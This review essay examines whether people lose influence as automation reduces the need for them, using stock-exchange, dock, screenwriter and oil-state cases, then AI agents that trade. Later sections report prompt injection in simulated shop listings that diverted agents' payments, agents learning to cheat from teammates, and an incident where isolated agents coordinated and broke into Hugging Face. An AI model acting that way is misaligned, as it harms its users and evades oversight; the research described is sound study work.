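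Even good advice may not be enough. Trading firms caught in the race for speed need an agreement that binds everyone more than they need better information. AI could help people negotiate such agreements and check that others keep them. Kulveit and colleagues propose AI delegates to represent people's interests, but a delegate can bargain only with what the person it represents has to offer, such as her work, money or vote.

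## Do people lose influence over a system that needs them less?

Stock exchanges and ports now run with far fewer people, and film studios may follow. What happened to their workers partly tests implicit alignment, the claim that institutions serve people because they need them.

The claim that people lose influence over a system when it needs them less would be supported by cases where groups lost their say after they became less needed, while similar groups that were still needed kept theirs. Groups that kept their influence long after they became unnecessary, or lost it while they were still needed, would be evidence against it. The order of events matters because a group may also lose its work to machines as a result of losing a political fight.

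People can be useful to a system without having leverage over it. Amazon can't ship parcels without pickers, but it can replace any one of them. People have leverage when they can all stop work at once and nobody else can quickly take over.

### Specialists on the New York Stock Exchange

In 2003 the New York Stock Exchange still assigned each stock to a specialist, who ran its auctions and had to buy or sell with their firm's money when prices became unstable. Specialists saw incoming orders before other traders did, and as members of the exchange they had some control over how it was run. *Blended Automation* (Beunza and Millo, 2015) describes how specialists lost both advantages, based on visits and interviews over a decade.

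From 2007, US regulators required the New York Stock Exchange to respond to an order within a second, but a manual auction could take 30 seconds. Between October 2006 and January 2007, the exchange moved its stocks to Hybrid, a system in which software could match almost any order automatically. *The Shrinking New York Stock Exchange Floor and the Hybrid Market* (Hendershott and Moulton, 2007) compares the month before each stock's switch with the month after. Floor traders' share of the exchange's volume fell from 15 to 11 per cent. But their share had been above 50 per cent in early 1999, so most of the decline came before Hybrid.

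The specialists' political defeats also came before Hybrid began. In 2003 the exchange's chairman, their main ally, resigned in a scandal over his pay, and regulators accused several specialists of trading ahead of their own clients. A later chief executive bought out the members' seats and took control of the board.

This sequence fits the claim only loosely. Electronic trading had been growing for years, so the specialists may have lost their allies because they had become less useful. But the people Beunza and Millo interviewed insisted that the exchange automated because the law required it, and the regulators behind the law objected to the specialists' privileges as well as their slowness.

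Hybrid worked so badly for the specialists that one firm handed back its licence. In 2008 a new chief executive brought floor traders into the redesign. Under the new design, people would run the auctions at the start and end of the day and during sudden price moves, and programs would do the rest. The exchange gave the specialists their own algorithms and a subsidy, and in return they gave up their early view of the orders.

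### When the floor closed

On 23 March 2020 the New York Stock Exchange closed its floor because of Covid-19, which let researchers test whether the people still working there mattered. *Does Floor Trading Matter?* (Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch, 2025) uses a difference-in-differences design, comparing the change in New York shares with the change in similar shares on NASDAQ, which has no floor. The comparison was needed because the pandemic was disrupting every share, so a change in New York shares alone could not be attributed to the closure.

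Suppose the average spread on New York shares rose from 10 to 30 basis points, while the spread on the NASDAQ shares rose from 10 to 28. The pandemic would account for 18 points of the New York increase and the closure for the other 2. In the real data, New York shares did get wider spreads than the comparison shares. They also had larger pricing errors (temporary departures from a share's underlying value), which grew by 2 to 6 per cent, according to the University at Buffalo's *Not so fast, robots* (2023).

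The researchers also studied two partial reopenings and concluded that people who meet in person pass on valuable information that algorithms lack. Roesch adds that clients can let a floor broker use some judgement.

The design assumes that, without the closure, both sets of shares would have moved in parallel. That is uncertain, because NASDAQ lists more technology companies and the pandemic did not hit every industry equally. People could also still trade electronically during the closure, so it tests the value of being there in person. The exchange lost little market share, according to the May 2020 Lincoln Daily News report *Will U.S. exchange trading floors still be relevant post-coronavirus?*, so even if investors noticed the difference, few moved their orders because of it.

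Beunza and Millo also cite the Flash Crash of 2010 as evidence that the floor was useful. Other exchanges had to cancel about 15,000 trades made at absurd prices, while the New York floor cancelled none. The floor's rules had slowed trading when prices moved too far, which gave people time to see that nothing had happened to the companies. But the pause may have helped more than the people did, and software now enforces price bands without them.

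The remaining floor traders are therefore modestly useful, and the exchange has kept them, as the claim would predict, but this has not restored the influence they lost. How useful they are also depends on whose needs count. *Automation, speed, and stock market quality* (Hendershott and Moulton, 2011) found that Hybrid cut the time to fill an order from 10 seconds to under one and made prices more efficient, but widened spreads. A trader who wanted speed needed the specialists less, while a small investor who could wait ten seconds may have been better off with them.

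### Dockworkers who sold their work rules

West Coast dockworkers had much more leverage than specialists, and in 1960 their union sold some of it by agreeing to drop restrictive work rules and let employers bring in machines. The rules had put eight men in a ship's hold where four might have been enough, and had required some cargo that arrived on pallets to be taken off and put back on before loading.

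In return, under ILWU Local 19's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement (M&M)* (1960), employers paid $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund for retirement benefits and guaranteed pay. The pay guarantee covered only men who were already fully registered, and it applied if the new methods reduced their hours but not if trade slumped. If dockworkers stopped work in breach of the agreement, employers could withhold up to $13,650 a day.

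The union did not expect to keep the old rules for ever. According to Keesling (1979), in *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends*, its leaders saw lorries and railways taking coastal cargo and feared that the government might impose something worse. Keesling's figures, from the employers' association, show what followed:

| Year | Hours worked | Tons handled per hour | Labour cost per hour |
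|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 23.8 million | 0.84 | $4.13 |
| 1969 | 24.3 million | 1.63 | $6.49 |
| 1977 | 12.0 million | 4.70 | $15.53 |

For nine years, dockworkers' productivity rose but the amount of work barely changed, because trade was growing. Then shipping containers spread and total hours halved. Consumer prices roughly doubled between 1960 and 1977, and dockworkers' total pay rose slightly less than that. Since this pay covered far fewer hours, dockworkers earned much more per hour than before, even after inflation. Employers moved nearly three times as much cargo for about the same total pay in real terms.

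Keesling estimates that the employers saved about $4.1 billion in labour costs. The 1960 fund and its 1966 successor together came to about $64 million, or 1.5 per cent of those savings. This comparison overstates what the employers gained from the agreement, because the estimate doesn't subtract the cost of cranes and new ships, and containers would probably have arrived anyway. Dockworkers also gained through wages. But the funds were clearly a small price for the right to change how the ports worked.

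The 1966 contract dropped the pay guarantee before the work disappeared. When containers began to cut hours, about 15,000 dockworkers struck for a total of 134 days in 1971 and 1972, as the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (1974) recounts in *Wage Chronology*. They won a new guarantee of 36 hours' pay a week for eligible "Class A" men and 18 hours for "Class B" men, who had less seniority.

The government then took back some of what the strike had won. A federal pay board cut the first wage rise from 72 cents an hour to 42, and a judge struck down a tax on containers that other workers had packed. Congress also passed a law to force an end to the strike, but the dockworkers settled before the president signed it.

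Dockworkers were able to win a better guarantee when ports needed half as much of their work because each hour of that work mattered more. In 1960 an hour's stoppage by one dockworker held up less than a ton of cargo, and by 1977 it held up almost five tons. Automation can therefore increase the leverage of the workers who remain, until a port can run without them, so their influence may not shrink in step with their numbers.

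The West Coast guarantee has survived in some form. The Pacific Maritime Association's *PMA-ILWU Contract* (2025) describes a guaranteed weekly income for eligible registered dockworkers, including those who lose work to technology, and assigns machine maintenance to union members. Some terminals there now use driverless cranes and trucks. The main losers were people who would have become dockworkers under the old rules, and they had no vote on the deal.

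### What the East Coast strike bought

Dockworkers on the East and Gulf Coasts have a separate union, which took a harder line. It struck for three days in October 2024 and settled the remaining dispute, over automation, the following January. Top pay will rise by 62 per cent over six years, from $39 to $63 an hour.

Until September 2030, USMX's *Master Contract* forbids both terminals that run without any human interaction and the use of remotely operated cranes to load ships. Employers may not use AI for clerical work. An employer who wants other new technology must negotiate with the local union for up to 120 days, then take any dispute to a joint committee and finally to an arbitrator. A terminal operator that breaks the rules can owe $10,000 a day, and if it refuses to admit the violation, the union may withhold labour.

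These terms are stronger than those of 1960 in one respect, because dockworkers kept some control over the machines instead of selling it. But an arbitrator can still approve a machine that the union opposes, and the ban on full automation allows much partial automation. For example, software can help an operator stack containers from an office. Each new crane of this type needs at least one operator when a terminal is serving ships and trucks at once. When it is serving only ships, the two sides negotiate the number locally. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*, written before the contract was public, reported that employers would add one job for every such crane, including those already in use. The signed contract does not change staffing on existing cranes.

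The gains were also uneven. A dockworker joining in October 2026 starts at $30 an hour, while one with four qualifying years earns $54. Newcomers can reach the top rate in four years, so the gap is temporary for those who get enough hours to qualify.

The strike's success is good evidence that people who can stop a port can bargain over automation, but weaker evidence that this power was enough by itself. A month before the 2024 presidential election, President Joe Biden declined to use a law that could have suspended the strike, and Donald Trump backed the union's position after winning. The government had used the same law against the West Coast strike in 1971. If it had done so in 2024, the dockworkers would have been just as useful to the ports but in a weaker position to bargain.

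### Screenwriters and their scripts

Hollywood writers struck over AI before it could replace most of them. Their strike stalled film and television production for nearly five months in 2023, and 99 per cent of those voting approved the resulting contract, according to Louisville Public Media (2023). Under the contract, studios can't require writers to use AI, must tell them when material they're given is AI-generated, and can't use such material to reduce their credit or pay.

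By the time the contract expired in May 2026, AI could write far better than it had in 2023. The two sides still reached a deal in less than a month of talks and kept all the protections. One might have expected studios to demand their removal if they had needed writers much less. According to the Writers Guild of America's *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA* (2026), a company must now also tell the union if it licenses writers' work to train a commercial AI system. The union can then ask to discuss the licence, including payment for writers.

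The new right is limited, because a company can go ahead without paying once it has held the discussion. Writers' leverage is also limited, because they can withhold new scripts by striking, but studios can license the scripts they already have to train systems that may reduce the need for new ones. Dockworkers never faced this problem, because their past labour could not be reused to unload ships.

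The protections also don't guarantee work. The contract sets a minimum number of writers for some series, but it can't make a studio produce a series. The union says a shrinking industry has reduced jobs and strained its health fund, which became the main subject of the talks. Companies agreed to put a projected $280 million more into the fund, while writers accepted higher costs and will have to earn more to qualify for cover. The share voting in favour of the contract fell to 90 per cent, according to the Writers Guild of America East's *WGA Ratifies 2026 Minimum Basic Agreement with AMPTP* (2026).

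Writers kept their AI terms while losing jobs, which seems to count against a simple link between need and influence. But the job losses had causes besides AI, including cuts in streaming spending, and studios still needed the writers they hired. The terms may also have survived because they cost studios little. A better test would be a contract round in which studios could fill their schedules without writers, but there hasn't been one.

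### Governments that live on oil

Oil states are a larger test, because a government that sells oil needs less money from its citizens. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after allowing for income and other differences. He proposed three explanations. The government can keep taxes low and buy support, so people have less reason to demand a say. It can also pay for stronger security forces. And the country can grow rich without the changes in education and work that often help people organise.

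Comparing countries may not show whether reliance on oil leads to dictatorship or the reverse. Two countries might each earn $10 billion a year from oil. One earns another $90 billion from everything else, while the other earns only another $10 billion because its dictator ruined the economy. Oil makes up 10 per cent of income in the first and 50 per cent in the second, so reliance on oil would be correlated with dictatorship even if the dictatorship came first.

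Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) tested whether oil weakens democracy by following countries over time, in some cases back to the nineteenth century. If it does, a country should become less democratic as its reliance on oil grows, or at least fall behind similar countries without oil. Haber and Menaldo found no such pattern, and in some of their tests greater reliance on oil went with more democracy.

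Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that looking at the whole period together obscures a change in the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in many countries. Ross and Andersen argue that oil did help autocrats stay in power once governments took over the industry. This fits implicit alignment well, because oil frees a government from relying on its taxpayers only once the government receives the money. But a theory that predicts an effect only after a certain date is easier to fit to the data, and Haber and Menaldo's results still rule out a general law that oil undermines democracy.

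Norway had been a democracy for decades when it found oil in the late 1960s, and it remained one. The evidence is therefore more consistent with oil helping existing autocrats than with oil turning democracies into dictatorships. An oil-funded dictator still needs soldiers and officials, so we can't learn from oil states what a government would do if it didn't need its people at all.

### Other sources of power

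Being needed has often failed to give people influence. Slave plantations depended almost entirely on enslaved people's work and gave them no rights. Delivery platforms also depend on couriers, but could impose deadlines on them because each courier was easy to replace. Dockworkers differ from couriers mainly because they are better organised. They act through one union along a whole coast, and employers can't simply hire outsiders to replace them.

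People can also keep influence without doing work that anyone needs. Most pensioners have stopped working, but they vote, own property and are legally entitled to an income. Public sympathy can also help, as it did for China's couriers after the magazine investigation. Ownership did not keep the New York exchange's members in control of the exchange, but it did get them money for their seats, which is more than a dismissed picker gets.

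So being needed is not people's only source of influence over a system. The evidence is still consistent with a weaker claim: while a group is hard to replace, others can't easily ignore it, and it can use that leverage to win rules and property that last after its work is no longer needed. The dockworkers of 1960 did this, though they had to strike again when the first guarantee disappeared.

But those other protections depend on people outside the group. A pensioner's income comes from taxes on people who work, and many of those people support pensions because they expect to grow old themselves. A dockworker who loses a job to a crane can still rely on courts and on politicians who want votes. In none of these cases did a whole population become unnecessary at once. The cases do suggest that people who expect to lose their leverage should bargain while they still have it, and should seek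 something harder to withdraw than a guarantee that expires with the next contract.

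## How are people adapting to AI agents that buy, sell and trade?

Dockworkers and screenwriters bargained collectively over automation. A person dealing with a company's AI agent alone can get her own agent, which might compare offers, haggle or manage her savings. Pension funds similarly used programs to hide their orders from faster traders. How well this works for ordinary people depends on how good their agents are and on what happens when millions of people use similar ones.

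### Announcements and actual use

Technology companies have built agents that browse websites for shoppers and agents that answer customers' questions for firms such as Amazon and Expedia. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) notes that designers of each kind had mostly assumed the other side would be human. Google has also launched a protocol that lets agents make payments, which it developed with more than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal. The number of partners shows that companies expect agents to spend money, but it doesn't measure how much agents spend.

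Figures on investors are a little better. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) cites a March 2026 survey of 938 American investors, in which 62 per cent said they used AI tools for investment decisions but only 22 per cent said they used them to help with portfolio decisions. Neither figure measures how many people let an agent place trades.

In professional finance, agents are more common as software features than as systems that control money. *Agents are invading. Will it stick?* (Graham, 2026) describes agent features as increasingly common in the tools that financial firms use for routine work. But *An agentic bank?* (Alexander and Xiao, 2026) says banks' claims about adopting AI deserve "a pinch of salt", because adoption has no clear definition and there is no agreed way to measure the return. *Agentic risk management could arrive ‘sooner than we think’* (Lipsky, 2026) reports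 that the models are capable enough, but that banks lack the systems and controls to run agents safely.

Human traders told Risk.net that they expect the risk of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships to keep them in work for a while (St. Clair, 2026, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*). They have an obvious interest in believing this, but the banks' lack of controls supports their view for now. The closure of the New York trading floor also gave some evidence that meeting in person is useful.

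### A test market for agents

Real markets in which agents deal mostly with one another are still rare, so Bansal and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, built a simulated one. In the larger version, agents for 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses. Each customer wanted either particular dishes and amenities, such as live music, from a Mexican restaurant or particular services from a contractor. The customer's agent searched for businesses, asked them questions, received offers and paid.

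The researchers scored each purchase by how much the customer gained:

gain = V × F − P

V is what the order is worth to her, set at twice its average price. F is 1 if the purchase includes everything she asked for and 0 if anything is missing, and P is the price she pays. If the average price is $12, the order is worth $24. A restaurant that charges $13 and has live music gives her a gain of $11, while one that charges $9 and has no music leaves her $9 worse off. So an agent has good reason to ask about the music before it pays.

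Using an ordinary search, the better models left customers better off than always buying from the cheapest restaurant with the right menu would have. When the search returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result.

The agents got worse results for customers when the search returned more businesses. With 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, by 44 per cent with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and by 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they found, which undermines the common argument that shopping agents will check every option.

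The agents also strongly favoured the first offer they received. Depending on the model and the type of business, they accepted it between 60 and 100 per cent of the time, and they seldom chose the third. Customers lose nothing by this if all the offers are equally good. But an agent that stops at the first offer can miss a better one, and a restaurant would gain more from replying faster than from improving its food. This would resemble the speed races on the London exchange, and a similar remedy might work. A marketplace could hold all offers for a minute and then show them together.

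Some simulated businesses cheated by inventing awards and reviews, spreading scare stories about their rivals, or writing descriptions that contained fake instructions to the customer's agent (prompt injection). Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these tactics. GPT-4o and two small open models were more vulnerable, and the fake instructions often led them to send every payment to the business that wrote them.

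These models are all from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates are probably outdated. The preference for first offers appeared in every model tested, including the strongest, so better models alone are less likely to remove it. The experiment also kept the market fixed, so nobody could learn from earlier sales as real sellers do. Some sellers already have reason to rewrite their product titles for shopping agents.

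Agents may also learn to cheat from each other. In November 2026 the researcher Sumer Vaid reported experiments in which AI agents that rarely cheated alone often cheated after seeing a teammate get away with it. If agents in a market behave the same way, a company that tests each agent separately will miss the problem.

### How far to seal off an agent economy

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) asks how closely markets for agents should be connected to the human economy. It calls a set of linked markets where agents trade with one another a "sandbox economy". The sandbox's permeability is how much events inside it affect people outside, and vice versa. A laboratory simulation is nearly sealed. If agents shop and trade in existing markets with ordinary money, there is no barrier, and the paper expects this to happen by default, without anyone designing it.

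In one example, two people's agents want the same holiday accommodation on the same date. One agent gives way, and the other pays it in a currency made for agents. The first agent can later spend this money on something its user cares about more. If people can't freely exchange the currency for pounds or dollars, a crash in its value might spoil some holidays without wiping out anyone's savings. But a market completely sealed off from the real economy would be useless, because the winning agent has to book a real room.

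A partial barrier is hard to keep up because it depends on everyone's choices. If one hotel chain accepts only the restricted currency while its rival takes dollars from any agent, the first chain will probably lose guests, even if its managers think the barrier is good for everyone. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a deliberately sealed market is difficult to create because, again, the system has no operator.

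They also propose a way to stop richer people's agents from buying up shared resources, such as computing time. Their scheme follows the philosopher Ronald Dworkin: each person would start with the same amount of agent currency, and the agents would bid against one another. The result passes Dworkin's "envy test" if nobody would prefer someone else's purchases and leftover money to their own.

But equal money does not make the agents equally good at bidding. If two people each start with 100 credits, and one person's agent pays 60 for something it could have bought for 40, that person has 20 fewer credits for everything else. Tomašev and colleagues concede this, and add that the scheme would need something extra for people who have no agent or don't want one.

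### Agents that work together

Agents could change the economy much more if they learned to run whole companies together. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) explain this in *Organizing Intelligence* with a model that separates competence (skill at tasks such as coding) from coordination (the ability to work well with others). More competent workers produce more in a firm of any size. Better coordination lets a firm grow larger before meetings and misunderstandings cancel out the benefits of dividing up the work.

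In their main example, the size at which a firm produces most per worker is

best size = 1.75 / (1 − c) − 1

where c is the workers' average coordination. If c is 0.75, the best size is 6 workers. If c is 0.95, it is 34. As c approaches 1, the best size grows without limit, and above 1 a larger firm always produces more per worker than a smaller one. People have limited attention and their own careers to think about, so human firms stay below this threshold in the model. Copies of one AI model might cross it, since they have the same training and can hand over their work in full. One giant AI firm could then take over any market large enough to buy its output.

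Imas and colleagues work out wages in an invented economy with twelve specialists (coders and writers) and two coordinators:

| Stage of AI | Specialist's wage | Coordinator's wage |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4.15 | 2.41 |
| AI about as capable as the average person | 2.90 | 1.30 |
| AI better than anyone at coding and writing, but still below the coordination threshold | 0.39 | 0.48 |

All fourteen people have jobs at every stage in the table, but specialists' pay falls by about 90%. Imas therefore expects AI to affect wages before it affects employment. If AI then crosses the coordination threshold, some coordinators lose their jobs.

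Jobs can also disappear suddenly. In another version, people refuse to work for less than 1, and AI gradually gets better at coordinating. All twelve specialists keep their jobs until c reaches about 0.85, so no one could see the loss coming from employment figures. At that point, firms made up only of AI become cheaper, and specialist employment drops straight to zero.

Imas and colleagues stress that these are scenarios, not forecasts. They also cite evidence that agents still coordinate badly. One 2025 study found that teams of agents failed at 41 to 87 per cent of tasks, and another found that adding agents reduced performance by 39 to 70 per cent on planning that must be done step by step. In September 2026 the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown attributed less than a tenth of recent breakthroughs to agents working together.

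But their list of coordination failures also includes an incident in July 2026, when about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents set up a message board during a security test. About 700 of them then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents failed at their assigned task, but hundreds of them cooperated on something nobody had asked for. It is therefore hard to tell from poor results on assigned work how well agents could coordinate for other purposes.

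### Investment agents that sell at the same time

Agents that never communicate can still act together if they follow similar rules. Kohli simulates agents that each manage one client's savings, check the risk every day and trade immediately. Half of them try to keep the portfolio's volatility (how much its value swings) below a limit. For a client with 60 per cent of her savings in shares, the limit is 12 per cent a year. If volatility rises to 24 per cent, her agent cuts her shares to 30 per cent of her savings. Some agents also halve a client's shares after a loss of more than 15 per cent.

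Either rule could be sensible for one cautious saver. But when many agents follow these rules, their selling makes prices lower and more volatile, which triggers more selling. Suppose that every 1 per cent fall leads agents to sell, which lowers prices by another 0.5 per cent. An initial fall of 2 per cent then leads to a further fall of 1 per cent, then 0.5, and so on, until prices have fallen by 4 per cent in total. The spiral is weaker in Kohli's main simulations because each additional sale moves the price less than the one before.

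Kohli looks at the worst 1 per cent of five-day price movements caused by agents. These falls start at 0.62 per cent if agents manage 1 per cent of the market, and at 2.16 per cent if they manage 15 per cent. Older automated advisers, which review each client about once a month on staggered dates, caused roughly half to two-thirds as much damage while giving the same advice. Average market volatility hardly changed, so a regulator who watched only that would miss the danger.

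Kohli also replayed past crashes with agents holding 10 per cent of the market. In 2020, when the shares in the simulation lost 39.7 per cent, agents would have deepened the fall by about 8.6 percentage points. In 2008 they would have made the fall slightly smaller, because they sold early and were buying again before prices reached the bottom.

In September 2026 a single provider had 80.5 per cent of the world's chatbot use. Kohli calculates that, at that level of concentration, the opinions of millions of clients' agents are about as varied as those of two independent investors. But spreading clients across more providers barely changed how much their agents sold in a crash. Differences of opinion mostly lead agents to move money from one share to another, whereas the risk rules require them to move it out of shares altogether.

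Changing those rules worked much better. The worst falls shrank by 63 per cent when the agents used more varied limits, spread their sales over several days and had a brake on their combined trading. Having a variety of providers did help if one model made a mistake. False news that reached only one model lowered prices by 1.05 per cent when 80 per cent of agents used that model, and by 0.19 per cent when 10 per cent did.

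The simulation can't show how likely such a crash is, because nobody knows how much money agents manage or how many of them will follow these rules. But the mechanism is familiar from the Flash Crash and the automated selling of 1987. In April 2026 the Bank of England said it was using simulations to test whether AI could cause herding that worsens market falls (Reuters, *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*, 2026).

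Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, went further that June in a speech, *Agents of change*. She warned that agents could cause a "market meltdown" if they all responded the same way to the same signal (The Next Web, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*, 2026). The Bank had long maintained that existing rules were enough to deal with AI, but Breeden said that "our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" (Seers, 2026) and suggested that agents might need their own rules. If Kohli is right, those rules should cover both which AI models agents use and how agents limit their clients' losses.

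Agents could also do harm by planning ahead. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes research by Winston Wei Dou and Itay Goldstein on how well-informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate "positive-feedback" investors, who buy because prices have risen and sell because prices have fallen. For example, speculators might buy a share at £100 and push its price up to £102. If other investors take the rise as a good sign and drive the price to £106, the speculators can sell to them at a profit.

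A personal agent might make its owner easier to exploit in this way. Kohli cites a 2024 study which found that language models' forecasts extrapolated recent share returns about three times as strongly as human forecasts did. An investor who delegates to such a model could end up chasing prices more than if she traded herself.

### Getting an agent of one's own

Companies generally know more about their prices than their customers do, and they have more practice at bargaining. A personal agent could reduce both advantages. It can ask questions that a busy person wouldn't bother with, and in Bansal and colleagues' market this helped customers find businesses that had what they wanted. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents could use zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method, to show that a buyer can afford something without revealing her whole budget. A seller would then find it harder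 to charge her the most she could pay.

However, some of the money an agent saves its user may come from other customers. Suppose a shop needs to earn an average of £100 on each coat, and 80 per cent of its customers have agents that can haggle 10 per cent off the listed price. The shop raises that price to about £108.70, so customers with agents pay about £97.80 and everyone else pays the full price. If everyone gets an agent, the shop lists the coat at about £111 and they all pay £100, as they did before, plus the cost of running the agents. An agent that finds someone a coat that suits her better produces a real gain, but haggling only divides up the money.

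This example also shows how delegation could stop being optional. Once most shoppers have agents, anyone without one pays more, much as people without a car found it harder to get around a city built for cars.

Having an agent may not be enough if other people's are better. Tomašev and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which more capable AI models negotiated better deals for their users. Small advantages could add up, because agents can make far more deals than people can. A better agent that saves its user 5p on each of 20 purchases a day would save her £365 a year, which might pay for the agent. Someone who can't afford the agent would miss out on the savings. Tomašev and colleagues compare this to high-frequency trading, and expect people to want agents that negotiate faster and faster.

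The evidence from trading is more mixed. In Asparouhova and colleagues' laboratory market, students with algorithms did better only if they also traded by hand. But those algorithms were simple programs that the students had to manage themselves. Modern agents can do much more.

The students' results suggest that people should keep some decisions for themselves. Bansal and colleagues likewise recommend that agents assist people instead of replacing them, especially in important transactions. Yet Breeden considers it unrealistic to have a person approve everything an agent does. If an agent makes 500 small decisions a day, checking each one for 30 seconds would take its user more than four hours. Checking only the one in a hundred that the agent flags as important would take two and a half minutes, but the user would have to trust the agent to flag the right ones.

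Tomašev and colleagues propose something similar for whole markets. One set of AI systems would monitor for fraud and other problems, a second would freeze suspicious transactions and collect evidence, and human experts would decide only the hardest cases. This would save the experts' attention for the cases where it matters most, but they would never see a problem that the first set of systems missed.

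People who rely on agents may also adapt to them. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people sometimes change their behaviour to match what an AI system expects of them. A traveller whose agent keeps booking beach hotels might start to think of herself as someone who likes beaches. Studies of recommender systems have struggled to separate such changes in taste from changes in what people see. Separating the two may be even harder when an agent makes the choice itself.

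A personal agent is usually run by a company too, and the user can't control what that company changes. During Allouah and colleagues' shopping experiment, Google updated Gemini, which changed the products the model chose. A shopper who relied on it would have started getting different products even though her preferences hadn't changed. She could switch to another agent if the new one could take over what the old one had learned about her.
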